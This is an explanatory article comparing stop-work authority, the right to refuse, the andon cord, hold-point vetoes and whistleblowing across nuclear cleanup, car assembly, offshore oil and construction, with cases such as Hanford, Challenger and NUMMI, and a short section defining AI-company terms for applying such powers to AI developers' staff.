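# Stop-work authority in hazardous industries and as a model for AI companies

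## What a power to halt work consists of

Stop-work authority is an employer's or regulator's rule that lets any worker on a job stop it when it seems unsafe, including other people's work on that job. Companies in oil and gas, construction and nuclear work use it widely. It is one kind of halt right, which is any formal power of a worker or workers' representative to stop work. Other kinds are the legal right to refuse a dangerous task and the andon cord, which car workers pull to call for help and, if necessary, stop the assembly line. Some people have proposed similar powers for staff at companies that build advanced AI.

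### A stop at Hanford

On Monday 20 March 2017, an employee at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, stopped some of the work at the tank farms, where underground tanks hold radioactive waste. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the employee doubted whether the contractor, Washington River Protection Solutions, was properly applying its controls on beryllium, a metal whose fine particles can cause an incurable lung disease. According to Exchange Monitor's *Stop Work Order Resolved at Hanford Tank Farm*, the stop, called by one union member, covered all intrusive operations and every activity in the tank farms that needed beryllium controls. Managers met the employee on Tuesday, they reached an agreement, and work resumed that afternoon. Nobody released details of what the employee thought was wrong.

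Under the Department of Energy's written procedure *Stop Work* (2010), which applies to every contractor on the site, an employee who stops a job makes sure the work is in a safe condition and immediately tells a supervisor and the affected workers. The supervisor must then settle the problem with that employee, and the two must agree on what has to happen before work restarts. If they can't agree, the job stays stopped and the dispute goes to company management and a union safety representative, who must then reach agreement. A safety representative is a worker whom colleagues choose to hold certain powers over safety, which in some countries include the power to halt work. An employee who wants to stay anonymous can ask a representative to initiate the stop.

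### The six questions

Six questions bring out how any such power works:

1. Who may stop the work?
2. On what grounds: certainty, reasonable belief or mere doubt?
3. What stops, and how far does the stop reach?
4. What happens next?
5. Who may restart the work?
6. What protects the person who stopped it?

At Hanford, everyone on the site may stop work, whichever company employs them. Other rules divide the power by role. The United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a guide for the union's negotiators, describes a California rule for oil refineries under which any employee may *recommend* that a process unit shut down, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit may shut it down without asking management. Most of the refinery's staff can therefore only advise a shutdown, and the operator decides whether to carry it out.

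The grounds for stopping work vary much more. The US regulation on worker safety at Department of Energy sites, as published by FindLaw, is at the demanding end. It lets a worker decline a task on a reasonable belief that it carries an imminent risk of death or serious harm and that there is too little time to use the normal channels. The Hanford procedure requires only that the employee believe there is a danger, and it also allows a stop to clarify instructions or propose extra controls. SLAC's *Stop Work Procedure* (2025), from a particle accelerator laboratory in California, requires anyone who hears a call to stop to do so even if the hazard is only a perceived one, and leaves discussion until afterwards. Exchange Monitor's *Hole Leads to Stop Work Order at Hanford Tank Farm* describes another case where doubt was enough, after workers found a hole in the ground near a waste tank. Such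 holes sometimes have harmless causes, such as a buried piece of wood rotting away, but the contractor's spokesman still approved of the stop, and the company planned to lower a camera into the hole before anyone lifted the stop.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows why it matters whether doubt is enough to stop work or proof of danger is required. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, because cold might keep the O-rings, the seals in the booster joints, from sealing in time. NASA managers objected strongly. Contractors normally had to show that a shuttle was ready to fly, but Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that his side had somehow ended up trying to prove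 the opposite that night: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that no such proof was available, since five of the seals did not fail even on the fatal flight. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation, and seven astronauts died the next day. The engineers had enough doubt to stop the launch if doubt had been sufficient grounds, but they could not have met a standard of certainty, even though they were right.

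The scope of a stop also varies from place to place. It may cover one person's task, a whole job or, under the Department of Energy's *Plateau Remediation Contract* for part of the Hanford cleanup, an "entire plant shutdown". The beryllium stop fell in between, covering a category of work across many tanks. Stopping can itself be hazardous. A worker can put down a wrench at any moment, but a chemical process needs an orderly shutdown, so US rules on highly hazardous chemicals require employers to assign emergency shutdowns to qualified operators.

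A stop's effectiveness depends on what happens next and who may restart the work. It achieves little if a supervisor can send the crew back to work after a minute's conversation. Hanford gives the person who stopped the job a say in whether it resumes. In the most serious cases at SLAC, the supervisor updates the safety controls, the department head and safety officials must concur, an associate laboratory director authorizes the restart, and the building manager releases the work. The worker who called the stop does not have to sign off, though anyone involved may appeal. SLAC's procedure has more experts review the hazard, while Hanford's makes it harder for management to rationalize a restart.

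People who stop work, refuse it or report a danger need protection from retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or exclusion. Most policies promise that there will be no retaliation, but the more useful ones are specific. An agreement between the United Steelworkers and Delaware City Refining guarantees pay, seniority and benefits during a refusal to the person who refuses and to everyone else it affects, even if the hazard later proves not to have existed. Covering the others matters because colleagues who lose wages when somebody else stops work have a reason to retaliate.

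### Telling the powers apart

The regulation for Department of Energy sites gives workers both a right to refuse and stop-work authority. Under the right to refuse, a worker may decline an assigned task that threatens that worker with imminent death or serious harm. This right covers only the worker's own task and safety, and does not let the worker halt other people's work. Stop-work authority lets a worker stop work after discovering that employees face imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards.

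Pulling the andon cord, best known from Toyota's assembly lines, first calls for help. An assembler who finds a part that won't fit pulls the cord, someone comes, and the line stops only if they can't solve the problem in time.

A veto is the power of a named reviewer to refuse approval before work starts or continues. *Appendix B to Part 50*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, sets out US quality rules for nuclear plants and allows for "hold points", stages of a job beyond which nobody may proceed until a designated representative consents. If the reviewer at a hold point does nothing, the work waits, whereas under stop-work authority it continues unless a worker halts it.

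Whistleblowing means reporting a danger or a violation to someone who can act on it. An engineer who tells a public inquiry what a company has left out is a whistleblower, but the report does not by itself stop work.

| Power | Who may stop | Grounds | What stops | What happens next | Who restarts | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-work authority (Hanford) | Any employee on site | Belief that there is a danger | The job, including other people's work | Talks with the supervisor, then with the union | Manager and employee together | Ban on reprisals |
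| Right to refuse (Department of Energy sites) | The worker with the task | Reasonable belief in imminent death or serious harm, and no time for normal channels | That worker's own task | Employer examines the hazard | Often nobody, as the job may never have stopped | Ban on reprisals |
| Andon cord | Assembly worker | A problem at the workstation | The line, if help comes too late | A colleague comes to help | Line staff, after a fix | Employer's own practice |
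| Veto (nuclear hold point) | Designated reviewer | Work not yet shown to meet requirements | The next stage | Correction and another look | The reviewer, by consenting | Independence from cost and schedule |
| Whistleblowing | Anyone who knows of the danger | Belief in a danger or violation | Nothing | The recipient decides whether to act | Nobody | Laws against retaliation, where they exist |

### Two borderline cases

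If a worker climbs down from a scaffold he thinks is unsafe and the foreman sends somebody else up, the worker has refused the task but hasn't stopped the job, and the danger has moved to another person. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* quotes Eric Bertolet, a safety manager at an industrial contractor, as saying that an employer can't simply bring in a more willing worker and has to look for the cause of the hazard. The United Steelworkers' model process would make this binding by barring management from giving the task to willing workers, on that shift or a later one, until the employee, the union and the employer are all satisfied. Under such a clause, a refusal stops the task for everybody and comes close to stop-work authority. A refusal has much the same effect when the person who refuses is hard to replace. US construction rules let a crane operator with a safety concern refuse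 to handle loads until a qualified person has determined that it is safe, so the lift doesn't happen in the meantime, even though the operator has declined only his own task.

So a policy's label is a poor guide to its contents. The union's guide presents a clause from its agreement with the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs as stop-work language. The clause is titled "The Right to Refuse Unsafe Work", and it relieves the employee who left the job from duty while an arbitrator considers the dispute. By the six questions, that is a right to refuse, though an unusually well protected one.

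The second case is a reviewer who withholds a signature. Allan McDonald directed the booster rocket project at Morton Thiokol and was at the launch site the night before Challenger flew. *Remembering Allan McDonald* (Berkes, 2021) recounts that his job was to sign a form approving the launch, and that he refused. Thiokol executives, whom Berkes describes as under pressure from NASA, signed in his place, so in practice McDonald had only declined a task of his own. At a true hold point, work cannot proceed without the consent of one designated person. If anyone held a veto that night, it was the company. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, had said he would not launch against Thiokol's recommendation, but Thiokol's managers gave up that veto after a private discussion of about half an hour.

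McDonald became a whistleblower twelve days after the explosion, when he stood up in a closed hearing and told the presidential commission that Thiokol had recommended against launching below 53 degrees. The company demoted him. It relented, and later promoted him, only after a congressman improvised protection for him by introducing a resolution that threatened its future NASA contracts.

### Rights, duties and mistaken stops

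Some employers give workers a right to stop work, and others make it a duty. The Department of Energy's workplace poster, *Job safety and health* (2024), lists stopping work among employees' rights. The department's *Stop Work Policy for Hanford Site Contractors* (2013) describes it as a "responsibility and authority". The same pairing appears in the US offshore rules, as in FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*. A worker who fails to stop work may be blamed for the accident if stopping was a duty, but has broken no rule if it was only a right.

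The United Steelworkers oppose the language of duty for this reason. Their guide quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who criticizes companies that require operators to intervene without specifying when, or without giving them the information to judge, and then use the policy against them after an accident. But a duty also gives a nervous employee an excuse, because it is easier to tell an impatient crew "I have to" than "I choose to". The union's objection seems strongest where the employer has left the conditions vague, which is also where an employee would find it hardest to know that the duty applied. A duty to *obey* a stop, which SLAC also imposes, is less of a problem because the person who hears the call has nothing to judge.

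Any right to halt work will produce two kinds of error. A false stop is a halt that turns out to have been unnecessary. A missed stop is a failure to halt work that was in fact dangerous, as with the Challenger launch. Looser grounds for halting should mean more false stops and fewer missed ones. False stops are easier to notice, because everyone on the site sees the lost time. A missed stop often leaves no trace, since most dangerous jobs end without an accident.

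A sensible procedure allows for mistaken stops and makes them easy to undo. The Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency that manages federal dams, had a temporary policy in its *Reclamation Manual* (2016) for cases where an employee had stopped a job without knowing some relevant fact. Work resumed if the supervisor and the employees involved agreed that nothing needed fixing and a second-line supervisor concurred.

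Some stops are hard to classify. In *Work halted over emergency response concerns after Hanford worker dies*, Cary describes a halt at the tank farms in April 2026, reportedly called by a union group because a dispatch computer might not readily identify some of the tank farms for emergency crews. The contractor in charge of emergency services maintained that the response to the worker's death had been well within standards, but the stop ended the same day with an agreement to add more locations to the system. It could be considered a false stop, since no emergency was under way, or an inexpensive way to fix the system.

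### Terms for AI companies

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They produce a model in a training run, a computation that runs continuously on many specialized chips for days to months and gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Engineers usually save copies of the weights along the way so they can resume a run after an interruption. Developers may then do further training runs to make the model more useful or teach it particular skills. A release makes the model available to people outside the company. The developer can either run the model as a service, which it can withdraw, or publish the weights, after which it cannot recall the copies. Employees often use a model before its release. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which capabilities or test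 findings call for safeguards, a delay or a halt. A developer may also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead.

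## The andon cord on the assembly line

Workers on Toyota's assembly lines can halt the factory by pulling the andon cord, but they ordinarily pull it to get someone to look at a small fault. Such faults would never be reported to a safety regulator. The Detroit News' *Big Three play catch-up to Toyota plant prowess* describes an example from the company's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky. A Camry reached Dwayne Crowder's work station with a patch covering some holes in the gearshift frame, so he couldn't plug in the clips that secure the electric wiring. He immediately pulled a yellow cord, which set off a string of lights.

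### From pull to stop

On a Toyota line the sequence runs roughly like this:

1. A worker who meets a problem pulls the cord, which runs along the line within reach. Some plants have a button instead.
2. A yellow light comes on, a tune plays, and a number lights up on a display board to show which station needs help. The board is the andon, from a Japanese word for lantern.
3. The line keeps moving while a team leader hurries over and works on the problem with the person who pulled.
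4. If they solve it in time, one of them pulls the cord again and the line never stops.
5. If the car reaches a fixed point first, the light turns red and the line stops.

The fixed point is the end of one work cycle, the roughly one-minute job that each worker repeats on every car. A 1992 Toyota booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), gives two reasons for letting the line run until then. The supervisor has time to solve the problem, and if the line does stop, all the stations stop together at the end of the cycle. If the line stopped as soon as someone pulled the cord, every other worker would have to stop mid-job, perhaps with a bolt half tightened, and resume later. Lean Blog (2026), drawing on Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, puts the time between pull and stop at perhaps 5 to 30 seconds.

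That leaves very little time to get help to a work station, so Toyota employs enough team leaders to respond quickly. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012), a visitor's account of the Takaoka plant in Japan, reports one team leader for every eight workers. Lean Blog's *Toyota Andon Cords and Buttons* (2014) reports that the leader arrives within seconds at Toyota plants, including the one in San Antonio.

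After a worker pulls the andon cord, the line stops unless somebody comes and cancels the stop. Journalists often write simply that the cord stops the line. BBC News' *The triumph of lean production* (2007), for instance, describes a Georgetown worker called Laura "stopping the production line" over a faulty seatbelt fitting. Lean Blog calls this wording a misnomer, but the word "alert" would understate the worker's power, because a manager can't keep the line running by ignoring her call.

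Workers can pull the cord on doubt alone. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota's methods, describes them doing so when they are unsure about something and want a second opinion. This low threshold is practical for Toyota because a second pull usually ends a mistaken stop within a few seconds, whereas a false stop at a construction site or a nuclear cleanup wastes hours of work.

The rules for restarting are looser than at Hanford, where the employee who stopped the job must agree before it resumes. A leader can cancel a pull or restart a stopped line by pulling the cord again. The car may still have a defect after a pull is cancelled, since the team may let it move on and leave the repair for later.

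### The loom that stopped itself

Toyota calls the principle behind the cord jidoka, and the principle is older than the car company. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) traces it to a loom that Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded the carmaker, designed to stop by itself when a thread broke. An ordinary power loom kept weaving after a thread broke and spoiled the cloth, so somebody had to watch it. According to Toyota's *Production System*, modern machines that stop themselves and light the andon likewise need a person only when something has gone wrong.

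On an assembly line, the worker does the job of the loom's thread detector. The main difference is that the line stops only after a delay, because stopping it idles everyone on it, whereas a stopped loom idles only itself. The delay seems to be nearly as old as the andon. According to Lean Blog, workers at the first andon may have pressed a button rather than pulled a cord. The button lit a yellow lamp, which turned red if the team had not recovered before the designated stopping point.

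### How often workers pull

Published counts of cord pulls differ widely. BBC News reports 2,000 a week at Georgetown. Gemba Academy, a training company citing the plant's own virtual tour, reports 5,000 a day for an output of 2,000 vehicles. That makes 25,000 over a five-day week, more than twelve times the BBC's figure. At that output, the BBC's figure means one pull for every five vehicles, and Gemba Academy's means two or three pulls per vehicle. The BBC may have been given a count of actual stops, since its report treats a pull and a stop as the same thing, but this is a guess.

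*The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) quotes Gary Convis, head of manufacturing at NUMMI, a California plant that General Motors and Toyota owned jointly. Convis estimated that workers on the final assembly line pulled the cord about 100 times a day and that the line was stopped for about 30 minutes per shift. He said that many of the pulls never stopped the line. The visitor to Takaoka also saw frequent pulls but only one stop. Most pulls probably don't stop the line, though neither account gives an exact share.

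Convis's figures allow a rough illustration of what the delay is worth. Suppose the 100 pulls divide evenly between two eight-hour shifts and one in five ends in a stop. Each shift then has 50 pulls and ten stops, and the ten stops last three minutes each. At one car every 60 seconds, which was NUMMI's pace for part of 1987, the shift loses 30 cars out of a possible 480. Now suppose that every pull stopped the line at once. The ten hard problems would still cost 30 minutes, but the forty easy ones, which the team had been fixing on the move, would halt the line as well. At 30 seconds each they would add 20 minutes, and the shift would lose 50 cars. (The number of pulls, the stoppage time and the pace come from Adler's study, and the other inputs are assumptions.)

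At Georgetown's reported 5,000 pulls a day, the plant would lose nearly 14 hours of line time daily even if each pull stopped a line for only ten seconds. If the cord stopped the line instantly, workers would have to pull it far less often and save it for problems they were sure about.

A good number of pulls is harder to define. Gemba Academy credits Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who did most to develop Toyota's production system, with saying that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. Convis told Adler that NUMMI could measure its progress on quality by the gradual fall in pulls and stoppage time. This measure works only if workers keep pulling the cord for every defect they see, because the count also falls when they give up on pulling it.

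Workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled the cord twice a week, according to the BBC, compared with 2,000 times a week at Toyota's Georgetown plant. The gap probably doesn't reflect only the number of problems at each plant, and the BBC attributed it to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. The comparison is crude because it doesn't account for the plants' size or output. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007), which helped make the comparison famous, now includes later information that changes the picture somewhat.

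### The same plant under new rules

The best-known case of workers moving from one system to the other is the plant in Fremont, California, that Convis helped to run. General Motors operated it from 1963 to 1982, and Adler calls its record on productivity, quality and labour relations abysmal. When it closed, it had more than 700 unresolved grievances, and about a quarter of the workforce was absent on a typical day. In 1984 GM and Toyota reopened it as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc., or NUMMI. GM marketed most of the cars, while Toyota controlled their design and ran the plant, which it modelled closely on Takaoka. The United Auto Workers represented the workforce, as it had under GM. About 85 percent of the hourly workers NUMMI hired in its first 20 months had worked at the old plant, among them its entire union leadership.

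Most of the figures below come from John Krafcik, a former quality engineer at NUMMI, whose comparison Adler reproduces. The absenteeism figures come from NUMMI's president.

| Measure | GM-Fremont | NUMMI | Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per car | 43.1 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Hours per car, adjusted for differences in product and technology | 29.1 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| *Consumer Reports* reliability index | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |
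| Absenteeism | 20–25% | 3–4% | Not given |

On the raw figures, NUMMI needed less than half the labour of the old plant, but after Krafcik adjusted for factors such as the size of the car and the number of welds, the saving was about a third. (Adler's table prints the adjusted total for Fremont as 48.5 hours, but its two components add up to 29.1.) A third is still a large improvement for a plant with mostly the same workers and less automation than GM's typical factory for compact cars.

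The new rules covered more than the cord. NUMMI put production workers into teams of five to seven, each with a team leader who was also an hourly worker and earned 40 cents an hour more, so the person who answered a pull was closer to a colleague than to a boss. The company replaced more than 80 job classifications with one, and let teams time their own work and write their own standard procedures. It also promised not to lay anyone off unless severe economic conditions threatened its survival. When falling sales in 1987 left the plant with 264 more workers than it needed, it put them through training or assigned them to work on improvements. This protection is broader than a promise not to punish anyone for pulling a cord, because a worker who believes that lost output will lead to layoffs has a reason to let a defect pass even when there is no threat of punishment.

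This system required more effort from workers. Under GM, an experienced worker was busy for about 45 seconds of each minute, and at NUMMI the norm was closer to 57. Yet everyone Adler interviewed, including critics, preferred NUMMI to the old Fremont plant. Ted Holman, a team leader in the body shop, said that workers there had only run "our own little jobs", while at NUMMI they ran the plant and stopped it if it wasn't running right.

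Bob Silva, a team leader from the union's minority faction, was much less impressed. He told Adler that managers had at first encouraged workers to pull the cord, but that group leaders, the lowest rank of management, had begun to run over and immediately pull it again to keep the line going, sometimes leaving without finding out what was wrong. The group leaders were answering to a production target, and Silva suspected that people higher up were working out who caused the downtime. Adler's later interviews suggested that the problem had been temporary, but it shows how managers can make workers' power to stop the line meaningless without changing a rule.

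Adler takes seriously several other explanations for NUMMI's success. The workers had been through a plant closure, and many feared another. Of those who lost their jobs at Fremont, 40 percent were still unemployed at the end of 1983. NUMMI put applicants through three days of tests, though the union had a say in hiring and the company eventually took most of those who applied. The car was also easy to build because it was a version of the Corolla, and Toyota had already solved most of the production problems. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, had a good answer to the argument that fear explained the improvement. He said that plenty of American plants had closed and laid people off without improving in this way, because their managers never changed their approach.

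Japanese-run car plants in Tennessee, Ohio and California did better than American-run ones. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Manufacturing Innovation* argues that they would not have done so if the special qualities of Japanese employees explained Japanese carmakers' success. This makes management the likelier cause, but the comparison can't separate the cord's effect from those of the teams, the job guarantee and the other changes that came with it. Adler warns that a single case can neither prove nor disprove a theory. NUMMI shows only that a workforce with a reputation for militancy, in a plant with a dreadful record, used the cord about a hundred times a day and output per worker still rose.

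### Trouble copying it

General Motors had entered the venture to learn Toyota's production system, but few of its people were in a position to learn it. It selected 16 managers for three-year stints at NUMMI, and the Federal Trade Commission's terms for approving the venture limited how many it could send. To compensate, GM opened a liaison office that arranged short tours for its staff and circulated material on NUMMI's methods. It also arranged summer internships. Toyota, meanwhile, brought in 30 to 60 trainers at a time, rotated them out after three months, and sent some on to its new plants in Ontario and Kentucky.

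On a short tour, it is easier to see the cord than to see that the team leader has enough slack to answer it, or that nobody will shout about the lost minutes afterwards. Joel Smith, the union's West Coast representative, told Adler that many visitors to NUMMI latched onto one feature and thought they had found the key, when the features did little in isolation. GM's managers also had habits to unlearn. Mark Hogan, the most senior of them at NUMMI, said that at GM it was easy to put the production schedule ahead of everything else, and that the hardest part of the move was applying all of the plant's principles consistently. By 1986 NUMMI was more productive than any other GM plant. The habit of putting production first apparently survives elsewhere in Detroit. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message* (2026) describes it at Ford and at Stellantis, the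 owner of Chrysler.

Hospitals have tried to adopt the cord too. In the early 2000s Virginia Mason, a medical centre in Seattle, studied Toyota's methods and introduced "patient safety alerts", which let any member of staff report a danger to a patient and, if it is serious enough, halt the procedure or process. The results are hard to judge for the same reason that counts of cord pulls at NUMMI are. More alerts may mean that care has become more dangerous or that staff have become readier to speak up. If injuries fall, another reform from the same years may be the cause, and comparing one hospital before and after can't show which was responsible. Lean Blog reports that healthcare students whom its author took around a Toyota plant were impressed to see the team leader helping and not yelling, a response that installing an alert system does not by itself produce.

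### What the cord can and can't catch

Much of the cord's value seems to come from how routine each pull is. An assembler at Toyota doesn't have to decide whether a problem justifies halting a whole category of work, as the employee at Hanford did. She asks for help, as her colleagues do all day, and someone whose job is to help arrives. If the help isn't enough, the line stops automatically, usually for minutes. Many of the reasons people hesitate to halt work, such as the fear of looking foolish, are weaker when the first step is so small.

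The cord suits problems that a worker can see on one car and a second person can check in seconds, such as a blocked hole or a loose seatbelt fitting. It is poorly suited to slower problems, even inside the factory. Carlos Romero, an assembly worker at NUMMI, told Adler that oil had dripped onto his head from above his station for more than a year while his American managers ignored his regular complaints. A visiting Japanese manager had the leak sealed by the next day. Other workers complained of overloaded jobs and strained backs, which build up over months, so there is no obvious moment to pull the cord.

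Toyota faced a much larger version of this problem when it recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010. The warnings had come from customers, after the cars had left the factory. The Systems Thinker, a management journal, points out that a worker has to know the exact steps of the process and notice that something is off to pull the cord at the right time. Nobody had a similar description of a worrying pattern of complaints. Akio Toyoda, then the company's president, conceded that it had reacted slowly and "failed to connect the dots."

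## Stop-work authority in oil and gas and construction

Workers on offshore oil platforms in US federal waters have stop-work authority under 30 CFR 250.1930. They usually stop a job because they believe somebody could die, whereas an assembler who pulls the andon cord usually wants help with a part that won't fit. An offshore job may also involve several companies. The next regulation, 250.1931, governs who has final authority on the platform.

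### The US offshore rule

The current text, in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, requires the operator, the company responsible for a well or platform, to have procedures for stopping dangerous work immediately. It gives the power to stop work to "all personnel", meaning the operator's employees and contracted workers. Including contractors matters because they do much of the work offshore. Cooks and cleaners seem to fall within "all personnel" too, but this is less certain because a neighbouring section leaves firms that provide domestic services out of its definition of a contractor.

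A worker may stop work or decline a task when there is an "imminent risk or danger". The rule defines this as any condition, activity or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. A worker can therefore stop a job to prevent an oil spill even if nobody is likely to get hurt.

The definition is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The Federal Register's *Published Proposed SEMS Rule* (2011) covered death or serious harm that could occur "immediately" or before enforcement procedures could remove the danger, and it required environmental harm to be imminent as well. The final definition has neither condition. A worker could therefore argue that a failed safety barrier is enough to stop work, even if nothing has leaked yet. But few workers will study the definition, and they are likely to remember the word "imminent"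 from their training.

Once someone calls a stop, the procedure is simple:

1. Everyone who receives the instruction complies immediately.
2. The person in charge of the job makes sure that it stops in an orderly and safe way.
3. The individual with "ultimate work authority" decides whether the danger exists, or still exists.
4. If it doesn't, work may resume, and someone records the decision in writing as soon as practicable.

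Ultimate work authority is the power to make final decisions about activities on the facility. The operator must make sure everyone aboard always knows who holds it, including when it passes from one person to another. If several facilities work together on one operation, such as a drilling rig attached to a platform, one person must hold it for all of them. In an emergency, the holder may take the most effective action he or she judges necessary.

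Unlike at Hanford, the worker who called the stop has no formal say in the restart. The 2011 proposal at least expected the worker to discuss the problem with colleagues, supervisors or safety representatives, but the final rule dropped that step. The final rule keeps the chain of command clear, which is valuable on a burning platform. But it also lets one person, who may well be responsible for the progress of the work, overrule the worker within minutes, and the main check on that decision is the written record.

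Operators must explain stop-work authority to all new personnel at orientation and review it at every safety meeting. They must also include it in every job safety analysis, a written breakdown of a task's steps and hazards that the crew sign before they begin. Operators keep records of the training and reviews for two years, but they do not have to count the stops. An inspector can therefore more easily check whether workers were told about the authority than whether anyone used it. California's refinery rule is better because employers there must document every recommendation to shut down a process and every shutdown that follows from a process hazard.

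The regulator can cite or fine an operator whose programme falls short, or begin proceedings to disqualify it from operating offshore. The rule allows workers to stop work "without fear of reprisal", but it provides no remedy for a worker whose employer retaliates.

### How the rule came about

Before 2010, offshore companies in the United States could choose whether to adopt a full safety management system. In 2009, the regulator proposed requiring four parts of such a system, covering hazard analysis, changes to equipment and procedures, operating procedures, and the condition of equipment. According to the Federal Register (2013), the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, which killed 11 people, convinced the regulator that it had to require a comprehensive system.

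The first mandatory version came out that October, without stop-work authority. In September 2011 the government proposed adding it, and the final rule followed in April 2013. Operators had until June 2014 to comply, more than four years after the explosion. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) now regulates offshore safety, and its fact sheet lists stop-work authority and ultimate work authority among the new requirements. The sections on these two authorities have not changed since.

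BSEE received 35 sets of comments on the proposal from oil and gas companies, trade associations, environmental groups and individuals. Some urged BSEE to withdraw it and rethink its approach. One objected to ultimate work authority, the definition of a facility, and the responsibilities and liabilities of contractors. Many in the industry worried about overlap with other agencies, such as the Coast Guard, which regulates vessels. Several asked to assign ultimate work authority to a position rather than a named person, since crews rotate, and BSEE agreed to allow either.

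Several commenters wanted workers to tell the operator about unsafe conditions before reporting them to the government. BSEE answered that nothing prevented this, and that workers could stop a job they thought posed an imminent danger, which would alert management. One commenter asked for an independent, anonymous survey at least every three years to check whether powers such as stopping work were established in practice. In the Federal Register, BSEE acknowledged the value of the idea but left it for future guidance or rulemaking. The current regulation does not require such a survey.

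BSEE estimated that the whole package, including independent audits, would cost about $17 million a year, down from $26.9 million in the proposal. That is about $130,000 a year for each of roughly 130 companies. For comparison, BSEE cited an underground blowout in 1987 that cost $274 million.

The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, has publicly said that its members support stop-work programmes and have implemented them. It has even said that all workers in the industry have stop-work authority, but the United Steelworkers point out that it gave no evidence for this.

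The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but has no power to regulate, also criticized the rule. In its 2016 report on the Macondo well, where the Deepwater Horizon was drilling, the CSB objected to making imminent risk the sole test for stopping work. Oil wells depend on several barriers, so losing one may put nobody in immediate danger while the others hold. The CSB thought the loss of a critical barrier should be reason enough to stop. Like the United Steelworkers, it also objected to the rule making stopping work a worker's "responsibility". British regulations, by contrast, give offshore safety representatives functions but state that these impose no duty on them.

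### Agreements with a union and policies from an employer

The offshore rule lets one person settle a dispute over a restart, but unions have tried to bargain for something closer to a joint decision. Gerard Borne led the United Steelworkers' work with managers at Shell's refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana, to develop a stop-work process. That work inspired the union's guide for negotiators, which is dedicated to him but doesn't reproduce the Norco procedure. The guide's fullest negotiated example comes from Delaware City Refining, where the union and the company revised their process in 2021.

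At the Delaware City refinery, an employee who believes in good faith that a job is unsafe or violates a safety policy or standard stops it and brings in the supervisor and a union steward. The supervisor assesses the job with the employee and, if necessary, consults more senior managers and the union's safety committee representatives. If that doesn't settle it, the department manager and the president of the union local assess the situation and report to the refinery manager. The company's vice president for safety and the union's national safety director can also help. If the assessment finds the job unsafe, management must direct the employee and everyone else not to do it until it is safe.

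So a dispute rises through the company and the union at the same time, and the employee never has to face the boss alone. The agreement doesn't state who decides if the two sides still disagree at the top, or that the employee who stopped the job must consent to a restart. Since the findings go to the refinery manager, the company may well make the final decision in practice.

Other agreements fill that gap. Under one at Chevron Phillips Chemical, work can't resume until those affected have discussed the safety issues and reached a consensus. This gives workers considerable leverage, though a consensus can be hard to reach when a large crew is waiting. Under the union's template contract, an unresolved dispute goes promptly to an arbitrator, who decides whether the employee acted in good faith. The employee is excused from the job in the meantime. Unlike the union's model process, the template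 doesn't expressly bar the company from giving the job to someone else during the arbitration, so a local that copied only the template would lack that protection.

Employers' own policies often allow work to be stopped on broader grounds. BP advertised in 2016 that anyone could stop a job "if something doesn't seem right". The utility Southern Company lets employees and contractors stop individual tasks or group operations when control of a risk is "not clearly established or understood", so uncertainty is itself a reason to stop. Some policies are narrower. A provision in one policy from NIST, the US government's measurement laboratory, requires staff to stop their own assigned activity if they believe in good faith that they are in imminent danger and can't remove the danger immediately. The belief must be one a reasonable person would share.

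The wording of the grounds for stopping work matters less than what happens when a manager disputes a stoppage. An employer that writes its own policy can make itself the judge of every dispute and change the rules later. A negotiated agreement gives the worker an ally the company didn't appoint and, in some cases, an outside arbitrator. Most of these protections depend on having a union. An employer without one could still appoint an outside arbitrator, but nobody would be in a position to insist on it.

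### Construction sites

Construction companies' stop-work policies vary, but on a typical large site the general contractor writes one and requires subcontractors to follow it. Workers hear about it at their site induction. For example, a labourer who sees people in a trench without supports tells them to get out and then tells the foreman. The foreman calls the general contractor's site manager or safety manager, who finds out what is wrong and gets the responsible company to fix it. A competent person inspects the trench, the foreman explains the change to the crew, and work resumes. The better policies also require a written record, so that later crews don't repeat the mistake.

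Stop-work authority is hard to put into practice on a construction site because the workers have different employers. If an electrician thinks a scaffold is unsafe, the electrician's foreman can't order the scaffolding company to repair it. The general contractor can, but it also has a completion date and may owe the client money for every day it is late. A stop by one crew can leave three others idle, and a subcontractor may fear that its workers' stops will lose it the next contract. A policy that protects workers from their own employer does little about these pressures. The general contractor would also have to promise not to penalize the subcontractor, and to allow extra time when a stop delays the job.

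A fire at a hydroelectric plant in Georgetown, Colorado, shows what can happen when a contract gives stop-work authority to the wrong people. In October 2007 a crew from the painting contractor RPI was recoating the inside of a penstock, a long tunnel that carries water to the turbines. The flammable solvent they were using to clean their equipment ignited, probably from a static spark. The fire spread to other buckets of solvent and epoxy in the tunnel, which had only one exit, and trapped and killed five of the 11 workers.

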